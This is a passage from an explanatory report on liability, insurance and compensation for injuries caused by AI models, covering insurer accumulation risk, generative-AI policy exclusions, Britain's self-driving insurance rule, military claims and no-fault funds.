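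These rules mostly protect the victim and leave businesses free to divide the cost among themselves. Mello (2025), in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, told a US House subcommittee that developers may disclaim liability and warranties when they license their tools to hospitals, and therefore have little incentive to reveal weaknesses. Mello added that most healthcare organisations do little vetting of AI tools before using them. A hospital that has not tested a model has no good way to judge whether a cap on the developer's liability is reasonable.

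### What an insurer needs to know

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate how often claims will occur, how large they will be and how likely they are to occur together. Past claims help with the first two if conditions stay the same, but they are much less useful for deliberate attacks or for a model that its developer keeps updating.

Injury claims can understate the harm a product causes. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care* (2024), Mello suggests that a poor model nobody can explain may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better, understandable one, because lawyers find it hard to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. An insurer that relies on past claims could then charge a low premium for a dangerous product.

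The third estimate is the hardest when every copy of a model has the same weakness. Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance every year of a $5 million loss from a fooled model. Expected claims are:

1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million a year

That average is the same whether the hospitals suffer separate attacks or one attack hits them all, but the bad years are very different:

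| | Separate attacks | One attack on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-100 year | About $90 million | $5 billion |
| Yearly cost per hospital of keeping that much money available, at 5% | $4,500 | $250,000 |

The expected loss is only $50,000 per hospital, so in the second case most of the premium would pay for the reserves the insurer has to hold. Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation, and it is the financial counterpart of a common-cause failure. Cyber insurers already face it, because a breach at a supplier that serves many hospitals (a "common link" in *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*) can affect all of them at once.

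An insurer can cap what it pays for any single event, but the hospitals then bear the remaining loss. It could also spread its business across hospitals that use different models, but this reduces its risk less than it seems to, because an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

### AI exclusions and AI cover

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Commercial general liability policies cover businesses when outsiders claim for injury or damage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced an exclusion for these policies that applies to bodily injury, property damage and other harm arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. The American insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025, excluding any use of AI in wording meant for policies that cover directors and professional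 services. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to implementing them.

The January wording defines generative AI as a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot that advises nurses clearly fits. A model that marks bleeds on scans arguably creates nothing, but an insurer might call its answer a response. The exclusion comes in several versions, so a deployer needs to check which one its insurer has used. The form in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, and does not affect cover for physical injuries. Vehicle accidents and medical malpractice normally come under separate policies,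 which these forms do not change.

According to insuranceintel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, generative AI liability is moving into cyber insurance, technology companies' professional cover and separate AI policies. This could leave a gap, because cyber policies often exclude bodily injury. A clinic whose chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice might then have no cover under either its general policy or its cyber policy.

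Munich Re has sold insurance on the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when a model performs worse than expected. Such a policy may suit a model that deteriorates, but it is a poor fit for one with a known weakness. If the insurer's tests showed before the policy began that altered images fool the model, a successful attack may not count as worse than expected. A buyer worried about attacks should seek a policy that explicitly covers them.

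### Driverless fleets and the British rule

Ordinary crashes are easier to insure, because insurers have long records of them and Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury claims than human-driven ones. California requires a manufacturer of driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. A serious injury can cost far more. In *Benavides*, the jury put Dillon Angulo's losses at about $70 million.

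Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first, even if the victim is the insured person. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *The Road Ahead* that this spares victims a long and costly claim against the manufacturer.

The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was liable to the victim. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss and will probably pass it on in premiums. This could well happen with a weakness that nobody can fix, if a court decides the car was not defective.

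The Act has several details that matter for machine learning:

- It covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so stickers on a sign would not defeat a claim.
- An insurer can refuse to pay an insured person for their own injuries if they failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay a pedestrian, but can recover that money from the insured person if the policy allows it.
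- Compensation falls if the victim was partly to blame.

### Claims by soldiers and against contractors

Under the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision, members of the US armed forces generally can't sue their government for injuries connected with their service. The rule can bar claims even when the service member was off duty. Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty and riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him and killed him. Lower courts dismissed his widow's claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called *Feres* difficult to justify but left it to Congress to change.

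One reason the Court has given for the rule is that service members and their families receive disability and death benefits. In 2019 Congress also allowed payments for some medical malpractice, and these payments might help a soldier harmed when a military hospital relied on a faulty model.

A soldier can sometimes sue the company that made military equipment. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects the company from a design claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of the dangers. The US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) confirmed that this protection covers only what the government directed. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor had bombed a US base in Afghanistan, and the Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The Court ruled 6–3 that an injured soldier could sue, because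 the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct.

Suppose a company supplies a model that detects people for an unmanned army truck. If the company disclosed that altered clothing could fool the model and the Pentagon then approved the design in detail, a soldier's claim would probably fail. If the Pentagon specified only a detection rate and left the design to the company, the claim could probably go ahead. The Court gave a similar example in which the government specified an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction.

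*Boyle* gives companies a good reason to disclose weaknesses, although a soldier may lose a claim because of that disclosure. *Hencely* may also raise the government's costs, since contractors are expected to reconsider their prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could widen or narrow contractors' protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains.

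### Compensation funds

Some scholars would replace most lawsuits with no-fault compensation. In 2019 the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed making manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' use, even without proof of a defect. Others see a model in the US vaccine injury programme, which has operated since 1988. A tax on vaccines funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with a listed injury that appears within a set time do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, but they must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer.

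A similar levy on driverless taxis could be small. Waymo's cars have about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, fleets that drove 500 million miles a year would have five such crashes a year. If each crash cost $5 million, a levy of 5 cents a mile would cover them.

The vaccine programme also shows how a fund can fall short, because it still caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, the amount Congress set in 1986. Its list of injuries would be hard to copy for medical AI, because a patient whose cancer a model missed was already ill, and someone would have to work out how much harm the delay caused. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, although a fund could vary the levy with each company's record. A fund also wouldn't solve the problem of accumulation, since one attack that seriously injured 50 people would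 cost $250 million, or ten years of revenue from the taxi levy.

Lawsuits also reveal evidence that companies would rather keep private, as *Benavides* did. A fund seems most useful for bystanders, if it can recover its payments from companies that left out reasonable safeguards and can demand their records.

### One injury in four settings

Suppose that a woman of 35 suffers a brain injury because someone deliberately fooled a model. Her care and lost earnings will cost $5 million. Who pays depends on where it happened:

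| Setting | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | What she may have to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in Britain | The taxi's insurer | The manufacturer if the car was defective, otherwise the insurer | Little, unless she was partly to blame |
| Car with driver assistance in the US | The driver's insurer, up to the policy limit | The driver's insurer and the carmaker, if she proves a defect | Losses above the driver's cover, and years of waiting |
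| US hospital using a device with full FDA approval | Her health insurer, for treatment | The hospital's or doctor's insurer if staff were negligent, with a capped share from the supplier | Most of the loss if staff were careful |
| US military vehicle, if she is a soldier | The government, through medical care and benefits | Taxpayers, and sometimes the contractor | Losses above her benefits |

In the assisted-car example, she may not recover all her losses even if she wins in court. Suppose her losses are $5 million, the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other money, and a jury finds the carmaker 33 percent responsible, as in *Benavides*. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she could receive $1.65 million from the carmaker and $100,000 from the driver's insurer, and would bear the remaining $3.25 million herself. She might also wait a long time, since the *Benavides*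 crash happened in 2019 and Tesla's appeal is still pending.

The hospital's insurer will probably pay if a careful radiologist would still have seen the bleed. Otherwise the patient would have to sue the supplier, and *Riegel* would block most such claims if the device had full FDA approval, though few AI devices do.

As a soldier, she could not sue the government, and her claim against the contractor would depend on how much of the design the Pentagon had approved. A civilian injured by the same vehicle in wartime combat could be worse off, because US law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities and the civilian might have no military benefits.
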